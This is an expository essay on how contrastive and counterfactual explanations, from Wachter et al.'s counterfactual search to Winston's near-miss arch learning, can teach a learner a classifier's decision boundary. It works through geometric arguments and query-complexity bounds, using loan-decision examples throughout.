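# Learning a decision boundary from contrastive and counterfactual explanations

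## Decision boundaries, contrastive explanations and the claim about learning

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one outcome occurred rather than another. When the outcome is a computer program's decision, the explanation is often a counterfactual explanation, which describes a changed input that would have led the program to decide differently. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example. A bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that they would have got the loan if they had earned £45,000.

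That is useful to the applicant, and may also be useful to anyone who wants to know how the bank decides in general. The claim examined here is that a learner, whether a person or another program, will work out the bank's rule faster from decisions paired with such alternatives than from the decisions alone.

The bank's program is a classifier, which takes an input (here, a list of facts about an applicant) and returns one of a fixed set of labels (here, "grant" or "refuse"). The decision boundary is the set of points at which the label changes. If the program used only income, the boundary would be a single income level. If it used income and savings, the boundary would be a line or curve on a chart of income against savings. With fifty variables, the boundary is a surface that can't be drawn. Learning the classifier means learning where the boundary lies.

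The refused applicant is the query input. The closest input that receives a different decision is its nearest alternative, and a query input and an alternative on the other side of the boundary form a contrast pair. Which input is closest depends on how someone chooses to measure distance, for example whether an extra £1,000 of income counts as a bigger change than an extra year in the same job. Two people who choose differently can get different nearest alternatives for the same applicant and classifier.

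### Why this rather than that

Interest in contrastive explanation predates its use in machine learning. Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, argued that explaining an event means giving its cause. But any event has many causes, and a question of the form "why P rather than Q?" narrows them down, where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is an alternative that did not (the foil).

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this literature to computer scientists, drawing on more than 250 social science publications. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that just as well.

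Contrastive explanations also take less work than full ones. In Miller's toy example of a program that classifies arthropods, six legs are enough to explain why an image was labelled "beetle" rather than "spider", but explaining the label "beetle" outright would also require covering the wings, eyes and stingers. Miller reports Lipton's condition that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. A refused applicant and a successful one who differ in income, age, debts and occupation make a poor contrast, since any of the four might have led to the refusal.

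In *Making a Difference*, Lipton ties the condition to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind a controlled experiment. Suppose Smith contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis, but not if Jones had it too. Lipton argues that Jones is only a substitute for the ideal comparison, which is Smith himself in a nearby possible world where he stayed well. Doctors cannot observe that world, but with a classifier, anyone with access to the program can enter the same applicant again with one number changed and see the result. This is a large part of why the philosophical idea suits software so well.

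Philosophers still disagree about whether every explanation is contrastive. In *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, Shan describes both positions and a third view, that the dispute is merely linguistic. The claim about learning doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that some contrasts be instructive. Miller's review is more directly relevant. Miller holds that the primary function of explanation is to help people learn, by giving them models they can use for prediction and control. This makes it reasonable to hope that contrasts teach people a classifier's rule, but it doesn't show that they do.

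### A search for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation. Training a classifier means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual explanation, they freeze the weights and adjust the input instead:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $x$ the query input, $y'$ the desired output and $x'$ the changed input. The first term penalises an $x'$ whose output misses the target, and the second penalises an $x'$ that is far from $x$. The researchers solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. Because the search can stop at a local optimum, they start it from several random points and keep the best result. That result is still not guaranteed to be the nearest alternative, so the term "counterfactual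 explanation" is used more broadly, for any changed input that gets a different decision.

For the distance they suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely feature $k$ varies across the population. A feature that varies a lot becomes cheap to change. Summing absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to favour solutions that change a few features and leave the rest alone, which makes them easier for people to follow.

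How much hangs on this choice is clear from an example with law students. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, and then searched for the changes that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. One student, predicted to do slightly better than average, had a grade-point average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. Under a plain squared distance, the search cut the grade-point average to 1.5 and barely touched the exam score, at 38.4. After the researchers rescaled each feature by its spread, the answer for the same student was 3.0 and 34. Someone trying to learn what the network cares about would draw opposite lessons from the two. (For another student, the first distance produced a grade-point average of minus 1.6.)

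In the same data, the search changed race to white for Black students, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race, but left race unchanged for white students. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant, because each counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a decision depends. A learner who saw pairs only for white students could easily conclude that race did not affect the prediction.

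They wanted the person receiving an explanation to understand a particular decision, have grounds to contest it, and see what to change for a better result next time. They did not aim to teach anyone the whole boundary. They wanted an explanation to contain the minimum information capable of altering the decision, and they noted that companies have trade secrets to protect. If contrast pairs turn out to reveal a lot about the boundary, that is a side effect of a format designed to keep explanations minimal, and some banks will not welcome it.

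### The arch and the near miss

The idea that a small difference can teach a learner a great deal goes back to a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Winston (1970), *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. Winston wrote a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes built out of toy blocks. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, describe it at work. The program first converted each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting another or two blocks touching. Then came four lessons:

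1. The teacher presented two upright blocks with a brick across the top and called it an arch. The program stored the description.
2. The teacher pushed the uprights together and said that this was not an arch. The program compared the two descriptions, found the contact between the uprights, and marked contact as forbidden.
3. The teacher presented a scene in which the uprights no longer supported the top block, again not an arch. The program marked support as required.
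4. The teacher replaced the top brick with a wedge and said that this was still an arch. The program looked up the smallest class it knew that contained both bricks and wedges, which was "prism", and loosened the description to match.

After four scenes the program had a serviceable definition: a prismatic body resting on two upright blocks that do not touch.

The scenes in the second and third lessons are near misses, non-examples that differ only slightly from an arch. A tower of cubes is not an arch either, but it differs from one in so many ways that the student cannot tell which difference matters. In *Learning*, a lecture to MIT students forty years later, Winston contrasted the arch lessons with methods that need thousands of examples and get very little from each. In the arch lessons, the student learns something definite from every example, with positive examples widening the concept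 and near misses narrowing it.

The demonstration proves less than it seems to. The program already had "supports" and "touches" in its vocabulary, so it only had to learn which relations mattered. Minsky and Papert also describe a worked example, without a measured comparison against a second learner trained on towers. And a person who already knew what an arch was chose every scene, using a selection rule (a rule for choosing which alternative the learner sees) that isolated one lesson at a time. An algorithm that returns the nearest alternative instead minimises distance from the query input, whatever the learner already knows, and the result may change income, savings and age by a little each. Winston makes a related point about people in his lecture, saying that teaching works only if teacher and student each know something about the other, including how the student learns.

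Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, apply near misses, a method for teaching machines, to explaining what machines have learned. A program that has learned the concept "grandfather" from a family tree can explain why Ian is Kate's grandfather by pointing to Jodie, who stands in the same relation to Kate but is female. The authors conjecture that what works for learning also works for explaining, but their experiment with people compared which kinds of explanation participants preferred, not what they learned.

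### Neighbouring ideas

Several other techniques have similar names or purposes. One is contrastive representation learning, which trains a neural network to give related inputs similar internal codes and unrelated inputs dissimilar ones. Unlike a contrastive explanation, it does not explain a particular decision.

A causal counterfactual describes how an applicant's life, including their debts, would have been different if their income had been higher. A counterfactual explanation describes only what the classifier would have returned. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. It can be true that they wouldn't trust the person if the birthday were different, but this tells us nothing about Capricorns.

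A prototype is a typical member of a class, such as a typical successful applicant. A learner can get an idea of the middle of the class from it, but little idea of where the class ends.

### What the learner is after

Suppose the bank's classifier refuses everyone who earns less than £45,000, but people who earn £35,000 repay their loans as reliably as people who earn more. Three learners might study the same contrast pairs for different purposes.

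An auditor wants to learn the model's rule, including its mistakes. The measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the auditor's prediction matches the model's output, whether or not the model is right. If the model wrongly refuses an application at £35,000, an auditor who predicts the refusal has a correct prediction for that input.

A trainee loan officer wants to know who will repay. If the model is wrong about an applicant, a trainee who has learned to predict its output will make the same error, and better explanations of a bad model only help the trainee learn its errors more efficiently. Contrastive pairs can teach the true categories only to the extent that their labels are correct. The labels may be correct because the model is accurate or because people who know the subject supplied them.

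To get the loan, the applicant needs to know only one change they can actually make, not the rest of the decision boundary. The nearest counterfactual may be useless if it alters something the applicant cannot change, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different ones. Good results for one of these learners do not carry over to the others, and specifying which learner is meant resolves much of the disagreement about whether counterfactual explanations "work".

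### The argument in four premises

For the auditor's task, learning the model's rule, the case for contrast pairs rests on four premises:

1. A query input with its nearest alternative carries more information about the boundary than the query input's label alone.
2. A learner can use the extra information.
3. The explanations that real software produces are near enough to the ideal for the information to survive.
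4. Real learners, programs and people alike, do learn better from them.

The premise that a contrastive pair carries more information than a single decision is trivial if read loosely, because a pair contains two labels and a single decision contains one. A fair experiment therefore compares a pair with two labelled examples. The pair's additional information is that the second case is the nearest one with a different outcome. If an applicant earning £30,000 is refused a loan, and £45,000 is the closest income at which they would get it, then we can infer that every income between the two would also be refused, other things equal, without those cases being listed. One refused and one successful applicant picked at random do not support this inference.

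To use that information, the learner has to know, or guess correctly, both the selection rule and the distance. Someone who takes the £45,000 for just another successful application has only two data points. When the pair differs in several features at once, the learner also has to work out how much each contributed. Lipton raised this difficulty about explanation in general and left it open.

A counterfactual explanation does not always give the ideal alternative, which is the nearest case that the model classifies differently. A search may end before finding that case, and some methods deliberately skip it because it does not resemble a real case or because the change is too small for a person to notice.

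Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, criticize an "alarming tendency" in the field to take the quality of explanations at face value. They cite a review in which only one in three studies of counterfactual explanations evaluated them with users. If users do better with contrast pairs, the reason may be that they see more examples, or a more even mix of refusals and successes. To show that the nearness of the alternative itself helps, an experimenter has to hold the number and mix of examples fixed and change only the rule that selects them.

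## What one nearest alternative reveals about a boundary

Suppose a bank's classifier uses only two numbers, income $x$ and savings $y$, each measured from a reference level so that it can be negative. The classifier grants a loan when $3x + 4y \geq 10$, so it refuses an applicant at $(0, 0)$, who scores 0. Distance here means straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

Any step away from (0, 0) splits into a part along the direction (3, 4) and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds length without changing the score, $3x + 4y$. The part along (3, 4) raises the score by 5 per unit of length, because $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The applicant is 10 points short, so the shortest successful step has length 2 and ends at (1.2, 1.6). Raising savings alone would take a step of length 2.5, and raising income alone would take one of 3.33.

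For a linear classifier that grants when $w \cdot x \geq b$, with any number of variables, the same reasoning gives the nearest boundary point as

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x - b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this same formula for a different purpose, finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it.

A learner can reverse this calculation to find the boundary, knowing only that it is a straight line and that the refusal at (0, 0) has its nearest alternative at (1.2, 1.6). The difference between the two points is 0.4 times (3, 4), so it gives the direction of $w$. The boundary must pass through (1.2, 1.6) at right angles to that direction, which makes it the line $1.2x + 1.6y = 4$. Multiplying by 2.5 gives the bank's rule, $3x + 4y = 10$. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Ravari, Mansouri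 and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction in any number of dimensions.

Counting helps explain why one pair can reveal so much about a boundary. With fifty variables, specifying a flat boundary takes fifty numbers (fifty weights and a threshold, less one because rescaling them all leaves the boundary unchanged). The nearest alternative provides fifty numbers, while a label provides only a yes or no.

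An applicant whom the bank accepts has no nearest refused point, because the classifier also accepts points on the boundary. From (4, 2), the closest boundary point is (2.8, 0.4), which is accepted. There are refused points arbitrarily close to it, so none of them is the closest to the applicant. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) allows the boundary point as the answer even though its label hasn't changed. DeepFool needs the label to change, so it lengthens its final step by 2%.

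### The empty ball

The pair also gives information that holds even if the boundary is curved. When income is the only variable, the pair determines the classifier's decision for every income between its two ends. With two variables, it determines the decision throughout a disc, so the classifier refuses everyone less than 2 away from (0, 0). Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, state this for any number of dimensions, where the disc becomes a ball. The result holds because a point inside the ball with the other label would have been a nearer alternative.

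The value of this guarantee depends heavily on the number of variables. A disc of diameter 1 fills 79% of a unit square, but in 20 dimensions a ball of diameter 1 fills only about one forty-millionth of the unit cube. So for a classifier with many variables, the ball guarantees little beyond the applicant's close neighbourhood, and most of a pair's value has to come from the direction in which the alternative lies.

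### Knowing the selection rule

If a learner sees a refusal at (0, 0) and a grant at (1.2, 1.6) but doesn't know that the second point is the nearest alternative, many lines could be the boundary. The rule might be $x \geq 1$, $y \geq 1.5$, or $x + y \geq 2$, since each of these fits both labels.

A learner who knows the selection rule can eliminate all three. Under $x \geq 1$, the nearest alternative to (0, 0) would have been (1, 0), but the learner received a different point. Mansouri and colleagues include this step in their definition of the version space, the set of rules still consistent with everything the learner has been told. They exclude even a candidate that agrees with every label if it would have produced a different alternative. Their motivating case is software that writes programs to meet a specification. A checker tests each candidate program and returns an input on which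 it fails. If the program-writer knows that the checker always returns the smallest failing input, it can discard every program that would have failed on a smaller one. One designer controls both the checker and the program-writer in this case, but Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that perfect knowledge of the selection rule is often too much to assume in other settings.

A learner without this information can misplace the boundary, because many standard training methods put it well clear of the examples on both sides. With only these two points, such a method would put the boundary halfway between them, at $3x + 4y = 5$. The slope is right because the alternative was the nearest, but the position is wrong, so the learner will wrongly predict a loan for everyone who scores between 5 and 10. Dissanayake and Dutta call this error "decision boundary shift", and it matters to anyone training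 one model to copy another.

A wrong guess about the distance can also mislead the learner. Suppose the bank's software minimises the sum of the absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues suggest doing after rescaling each feature. A pound of extra savings raises the score more than a pound of extra income, so the software puts the whole change into savings and returns (0, 2.5). A learner who assumes Euclidean distance will draw the boundary at $y = 2.5$ and conclude that income is irrelevant. One who knows the true distance avoids that mistake but still can't recover the line from a single pair, as they could if the software used Euclidean distance. They can infer only that the boundary passes through (0, 2.5) and that savings carry at least as much weight as income.

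Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, show that when the classifier may be complicated, whether an alternative is informative depends heavily on how it was selected. By their minimal standard, an explanation is informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions, on a random sample of inputs, that the query's own label had left open. Suppose the learner knows only that the classifier thresholds some continuous score. An arbitrary point with the other label is then uninformative, because any candidate function can be changed in a small region around that point to produce the required label without changing any prediction in the sample. An exactly nearest alternative is informative, because no such small change can make a function that grants loans throughout part of the empty ball consistent with the explanation. Arbitrary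 alternatives become informative only when the learner can assume something simpler, such as a decision tree of limited depth or a score that can't change too fast.

### Curved boundaries and the right angle

Most classifiers that people want explained have nonlinear boundaries. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that part of the linear result still holds for any smooth boundary: the segment from the query input to its nearest alternative meets the boundary at a right angle.

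The proof uses the empty ball, which is centered on the query input and just reaches the nearest alternative. The boundary cannot enter the ball, so at the alternative it touches the ball's surface without crossing it. Two smooth surfaces that touch in this way share a tangent plane, the flat surface that best matches them at that point. The segment from the query to the alternative is a radius of the ball, so it is perpendicular to this plane. Informally, if the segment met the boundary at a slant, some nearby point on the boundary would be closer to the query.

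So if the boundary is smooth, a contrast pair gives the learner one point on it and its tilt at that point. The inferred tilt may not match a boundary with corners. Suppose a decision tree grants a loan when $x \geq 1$ and $y \geq 1$. From (0, 0), the nearest alternative is the corner (1, 1), so the learner infers the diagonal $x + y = 2$, which touches the region at its corner but doesn't run along either edge.

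The right angle can also be used to check software meant to return the nearest alternative. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) applies this check to DeepFool, which handles curved boundaries by repeatedly treating them as flat, and reports that the steps it finds are often not perpendicular to the boundary, so those steps cannot be minimal. A step can pass the check and still not be minimal. From a point inside a circle but off its centre, the line through the centre meets the circle at right angles on both the near side and the far side, though only the near side is the closest point.

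If the boundary curves gently, the tangent plane remains useful to a learner for some distance from the point of contact. Near that point, the gap between the plane and the boundary grows with the square of the distance travelled. On a circle of radius 10, for example, the gap is about 0.05 after moving 1 unit along the tangent and about 0.2 after moving 2 units.

Some older evidence on how curved real boundaries are comes from *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), which measured the boundaries of two small image classifiers at the boundary points closest to 1,000 images. The boundary was almost flat in the large majority of directions and noticeably curved in a few. The same few directions recurred from image to image, and small changes along them flipped the label most easily. A tangent plane would therefore have approximated the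 boundary well in most directions, but poorly in those to which the classifier was most sensitive.

### Building a region out of planes

Many pairs give the learner many tangent planes. Suppose the region where the classifier outputs "grant" is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two granted points stays inside it. Then the whole region lies on one side of each plane, and the learner can predict "grant" for any point on the correct side of all the planes collected so far. Those points form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, that contains the true region. The learner's only mistake is to predict "grant" for some points outside the true region, and each new plane can remove some of these errors but cannot add any.

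If the region is a circle and the tangents are evenly spaced, four tangents form a square whose area is 27% too large. Eight tangents reduce the excess to 5.5%, and sixteen reduce it to 1.3%. Each doubling of the number of pairs cuts the excess to about a quarter.

More dimensions spoil this. Dissanayake and Dutta show that, after $n$ random queries on a convex region with a smooth boundary, the expected share of inputs on which the polytope and the classifier disagree is of order

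$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of variables and $n$ is large. Hoehner (2025), in *From Circles to Convex Bodies*, a survey of the mathematics of such approximations, explains the exponent. The boundary of a $d$-dimensional region is a surface with $d-1$ dimensions. If $n$ flat faces share it out, each covers a patch about $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ wide. The gap between a face and the surface grows with the square of that width, which supplies the 2.

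| Variables | Error shrinks in proportion to | Queries needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1/n^2$ | about 3 times as many |
| 3 | $1/n$ | 10 times as many |
| 11 | $1/n^{1/5}$ | 100,000 times as many |
| 21 | $1/n^{1/10}$ | 10 billion times as many |

With 21 variables, which would not be unusual for a lending model, even halving the error takes about a thousand times as many queries.

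Choosing the queries more cleverly would not improve the method much. Hoehner's survey covers both the best possible placement of the faces and random placement, and the exponent is the same for smooth regions that curve in every direction. Choosing well improves only the constant factor, mainly by putting more faces where the boundary curves most. This doesn't help with a ball, which curves equally everywhere, so mathematicians use the ball as the standard hard case.

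Dissanayake and Dutta tested their rate on part of a sphere and found that the error fell faster than the formula predicts. No arrangement of flat faces can beat the formula's exponent for a sphere in the long run, so the faster fall presumably reflects the numbers of queries they tried. Still, it suggests that early queries reduce the error more than the table implies.

The error also shrinks faster than this rate when the boundary is flat in most directions. A cylinder-like boundary that curves in only two directions is no harder to wrap than a ball in three dimensions, however many flat directions it has. If a classifier's boundary were like that everywhere, the error would shrink like $1/n$ even with 21 variables. Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues give some reason to hope that real boundaries are mostly flat, but they cover only small neighbourhoods in two old image networks.

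Convexity is the bigger assumption. Fawzi and colleagues also blended images that an ImageNet classifier had put in the same class. Blends of two images kept the label about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not, so the regions were not convex. Without convexity, a tangent plane can cut through a region, so the area enclosed by several tangent planes may not contain the whole region.

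### Three hard cases

Suppose the classifier grants a loan when $x^2 + y^2 \geq 4$ and refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 2. Every point on the circle is equally near to a query at its centre, (0, 0), so the software has to pick one. If it picks (1.2, 1.6), the query and its alternative are the same pair that the straight-line bank produced. A learner who assumes a straight boundary will then recover $3x + 4y = 10$ with full confidence and wrongly predict a refusal at (−3, −3).

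The pair gives the correct tangent at (1.2, 1.6), and the empty ball covers the entire refused region, but the learner cannot tell that the region stops there. In the earlier example, one pair was enough to determine the whole boundary because the learner already knew that the boundary was straight. A learner who knows instead that the boundary is a circle needs two pairs from off-centre queries. If the nearest alternative to (1, 0) is (2, 0) and the nearest alternative to (0, 1) is (0, 2), then the segments joining each pair both pass through the centre when extended backwards, so the centre is where they cross, at (0, 0).

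**A concave boundary.** If the refused region is inside the same circle and the granted region surrounds it, every pair still yields a correct tangent, and the learner can build the refused region, rather than the granted one, as an intersection. But Dissanayake and Dutta point out that evenly spaced tangents then require much denser queries. Lines running outwards from the centre spread apart, so two queries 0.1 apart at a distance of 0.5 from the centre have alternatives 0.4 apart on the boundary. Lines from queries outside the circle converge, so a gap of 0.1 at a distance of 4 from the centre shrinks to 0.05. If a bank offers alternatives only to applicants it refuses, the learner can't query from outside the circle.

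A pair may not reveal every region of approvals. If the earlier rule, $3x + 4y \geq 10$, also had a small island of approvals, a disc of radius 0.1 centred on (−5, 0), the pair from (0, 0) would not change, because the island is 4.9 away and the main boundary is only 2 away. The learner can conclude only that no island lies within the empty ball.

Nearest alternatives make islands easier to find than labels do. A label reveals this island only if the query lands on it. With alternatives, any refused query closer to the island than to the main boundary reveals it, and (−8, −4) does so from about 5 units away. If the bank explains only its refusals, however, alternatives don't make it easier to find a small pocket of refusals surrounded by approvals. The approved applicants around the pocket get no alternatives, so the learner has to query a point inside it.

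For networks whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, Dissanayake and Dutta turn this into a bound. They divide the input space into cells small enough for the boundary to be flat inside nearly every cell it crosses. Each such cell has a catchment, the set of queries whose nearest alternative falls in it. If the boundary crosses $k$ cells and the smallest catchment takes up a share $v$ of the input space, then $n$ random queries reach every cell with probability at least

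$$1 - k(1-v)^n$$

With $k = 100$ cells and a smallest catchment of $v = 0.1\%$, about 7,600 queries give at least a 95% chance of missing none of them. But a learner who doesn't already know the boundary doesn't know $k$ or $v$ either, so can't tell when to stop.

There is some evidence that islands are uncommon in image classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of same-class inputs in each of three set-ups, including some deliberately distorted images, and always found a path between the two inputs that stayed within the class. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, went further with six ImageNet classifiers. They joined four images of one class into a closed loop and tried to stretch a surface across it without leaving the class. All 6,000 attempts succeeded at the resolution they used.

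Neither result rules out the following cases. A search that starts from sampled inputs will miss an island that contains none of them. In three or more dimensions, a surface within a class can stretch across a loop even if the class surrounds a pocket of another class, much as a rubber band around a ball can slip off the side. A connected region can also have a distant arm that contains no query's nearest alternative until someone queries a point near it.

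## How many examples a learner needs when each comes with its nearest alternative

A learner needed one contrast pair to find the bank's boundary if they knew it was straight, and two if they knew it was a circle. Mansouri and colleagues ask how many pairs other kinds of rule require. Their learner starts with a set of candidate rules, which learning theorists call a concept class (for example, every rule that uses a single income threshold), and has to find out which candidate is the classifier's real rule.

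Learning goes in rounds:

1. The learner picks an input and asks for its label.
2. An oracle, the field's word for whatever answers the queries, returns the correct label plus a second input with its own label. The selection rule limits which second inputs the oracle may return. If several qualify, it may return any of them, and if none does, it reports that.
3. The learner strikes out every candidate that disagrees with either label, and also every candidate under which the selection rule would not have allowed that second input.

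The surviving candidates make up the version space. Learning ends when only one is left or, under a looser standard, when every survivor disagrees with the real rule on at most a share ε of all inputs. The sample complexity is the number of rounds the best learner needs in the worst case, where the rule is the hardest to find and the oracle always makes the least helpful choice available.

For comparison, Mansouri and colleagues use a learner who makes only membership queries, each of which returns just the label of one input. Each round with an alternative gives two labelled inputs, so merely halving the number of rounds would not be impressive.

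The oracle can select the alternative by either of two rules. In the minimum-distance model, it returns a nearest alternative. In the proximity model, the learner gives a radius along with the input, and the oracle returns any input within that radius that has the other label, or reports that there is none. The proximity model never needs fewer rounds than the minimum-distance model. When the number of inputs is finite, it doesn't need vastly more, because the learner can find a nearest alternative by binary search on the radius, which takes about $\log_2 s$ rounds if there are $s$ possible distances from the input.

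### From many queries to one or two

| Kind of rule | Labels only | Any alternative within a chosen radius | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold between 0 and 1 | order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1 |
| A box in $k$ dimensions | order $k\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | at least order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, at most order $\log(k/\varepsilon)$ | 2 |
| "All of these features are present", $m$ yes/no features | $m$ | order $\log m$ | 1 |
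| The same, but the rule may also require features to be absent | at least $2^m-1$ | at most $2\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ | 2 |

The figures in the last column are for finding the rule exactly, not just approximately.

With labels alone, a learner looking for a threshold can halve the remaining interval with each query, so ten queries locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the original interval. In the minimum-distance model, any single query is enough, because the nearest alternative is always the threshold itself. The proximity model helps much less. A query and a radius divide the remaining interval into at most four parts, and the oracle can always return the point at the edge of the radius, so the learner finds out only which part contains the threshold. It still needs five queries, and could do as well with two labels per round.

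A box rule grants a loan when every feature lies within its own range. Suppose each of the $k$ features runs from 0 to 1. The learner asks about the point where every feature is 0 and receives the nearest point in the box. That point is the box's lowest corner, which gives all $k$ lower limits. A query at the opposite extreme gives the $k$ upper limits. With labels alone, the learner needs an input inside the box to start from and must then search for each of the $2k$ limits.

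In the earlier example, a decision tree that granted loans for $x \geq 1$ and $y \geq 1$ returned the corner (1, 1), and a learner who expected a smooth boundary mistakenly inferred a diagonal line. A learner who expects a box would infer the correct boundary from the same corner.

The third row of the table covers monotone monomials, rules that label an input "yes" when it has every feature on some list. Distance here is Hamming distance, the number of features on which two inputs differ. Suppose there are four features and the rule is $v_2$ AND $v_4$. The learner asks about 0000, an input with no features, and the oracle labels it "no". The nearest "yes" input has $v_2$ and $v_4$ but no other features, since each extra one would add distance. The oracle therefore returns 0101, and the ones in that string show the learner which features are in the rule.

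The learner can read it this way only if it knows how the oracle selects its answer. Of the sixteen candidates, three fit both labels: $v_2$ alone, $v_4$ alone, and $v_2$ AND $v_4$. Knowing the selection method eliminates the first two, because the oracle would have returned 0100 for $v_2$ alone and 0001 for $v_4$ alone.

With labels alone, the learner can test the features one at a time by asking about 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. No method needs fewer queries in the worst case, where each label rules out at most half of the remaining candidates, of which there are $2^m$ at the start. With 1,000 features, the learner needs 1,000 queries instead of one.

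A rule may also require some features to be absent, as in $v_2$ AND NOT $v_1$. The nearest "yes" to 0000 is then 0100, and the nearest "yes" to 1111 is 0111. These two answers agree on the features that matter ($v_1$ off, $v_2$ on) and differ on the others, so two queries are enough. With only labels, the learner may need many more. A rule that fixes all $m$ features accepts a single input, and the learner may get "no" for almost every other input before finding it. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved that $2^m-1$ queries can be necessary. With nearest alternatives, two queries are enough even if the learner doesn't know whether the features are joined by AND or by OR.

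Some of this saving might come from seeing any example of the other class, near or far. To separate the two effects, Mansouri and colleagues treat all inputs as equally far apart, so that any input with the other label counts as nearest. The number of queries the learner needs is then within two of the number needed by a learner who makes membership queries and can also request one example of each class. For monotone monomials over 1,000 features, that is at least 998 queries, compared with one under Hamming distance, so nearly all of the saving comes from nearness. But nearness adds nothing when, for example, exactly one of 1,000 inputs is labelled "yes". Labels alone may then take 999 queries, while any alternative to a "no" must be the "yes" input, so the learner finds it after one query.

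### When the nearest alternative reveals almost nothing

Suppose we add one yes/no field to the input, and the classifier reverses its decision whenever that field is set. Flipping the new field then always gives an alternative one step away. The learner can predict this alternative without asking, so the oracle can answer every query with it and reveal only the label. Learning monotone monomials again takes $m$ queries. The same change removes the benefit of nearest alternatives for any class of rules on yes/no features, though Mansouri and colleagues concede that the resulting class is somewhat unnatural.

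Parity rules are a less contrived example. The classifier counts how many features on a hidden list are present and outputs yes if the count is odd. Changing any listed feature changes the decision, so the nearest alternative always differs by one feature. In the worst case, the oracle flips the same listed feature every time. The learner then finds out only that this feature is on the list, and still needs at least $m-1$ queries, compared with $m$ without alternatives. This result depends on how the oracle breaks ties, since an oracle that varied its choice would gradually reveal the rest of the list.

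The failure most relevant to a bank involves decision lists, which apply a series of tests in order and stop at the first that succeeds. Suppose a bank decides as follows, using only yes/no fields:

1. If the applicant has a guarantor, grant the loan.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has been bankrupt, refuse.
3. Otherwise, grant the loan only if the applicant meets every condition on a hidden list, which covers the remaining fields.

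The learner knows the first two steps and is trying to learn the third. The oracle can always return the same applicant with a guarantor when the applicant fails the hidden conditions, and the same applicant with a bankruptcy when the applicant passes them. Each alternative differs from the applicant in only one field and gives the learner no information about the hidden conditions. If the learner asks about someone with a guarantor, the alternative may be the same person without one, but a membership query about that person would have given the same information. So each query yields at most one label that depends on the hidden conditions, and the learner needs at least $2^{m-2}-1$ queries. With 20 fields, that is 262,143.

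A real system could easily behave like this, telling every refused applicant to find a guarantor. But the number is huge because the learner must find the exact rule. The lists that are hardest to identify have hidden conditions that fix every remaining field, and almost nobody meets such conditions. An auditor who guessed that step 3 refuses everyone would be wrong about roughly one in a million possible applications, which is excellent fidelity if all applications are equally likely. The saving from $2^m-1$ queries to 2 also depends on requiring the exact rule, since a learner that accepted an approximate rule would never have needed $2^m-1$.

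### A limit that no distance can beat

A different distance might help in some of these cases, but Mansouri and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds for every distance when the number of inputs is finite. They derive it from self-directed learning, an older model in which the learner chooses the order of the inputs, predicts each label, and then sees the correct one, with only wrong predictions counted. *The Power of Self-Directed Learning* (Goldman and Sloan, 1994) gives the example of an allergist who must eventually test every patient for every allergen. The number of tests is fixed, so the allergist tries to order them to make few bad predictions about how to run each one.

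Goldman and Sloan show that a learner who chooses the order of its inputs can learn a monotone monomial with one mistake. The learner starts with the input that has no features, then takes those with one, then those with two, and predicts "no" each time. If the rule is $v_2$ AND $v_4$, the first wrong prediction comes at 0101, which identifies the rule. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) recounts that one mistake is also enough for a threshold, whereas a learner who has to take $n$ inputs in the worst order makes about $\log n$ mistakes.

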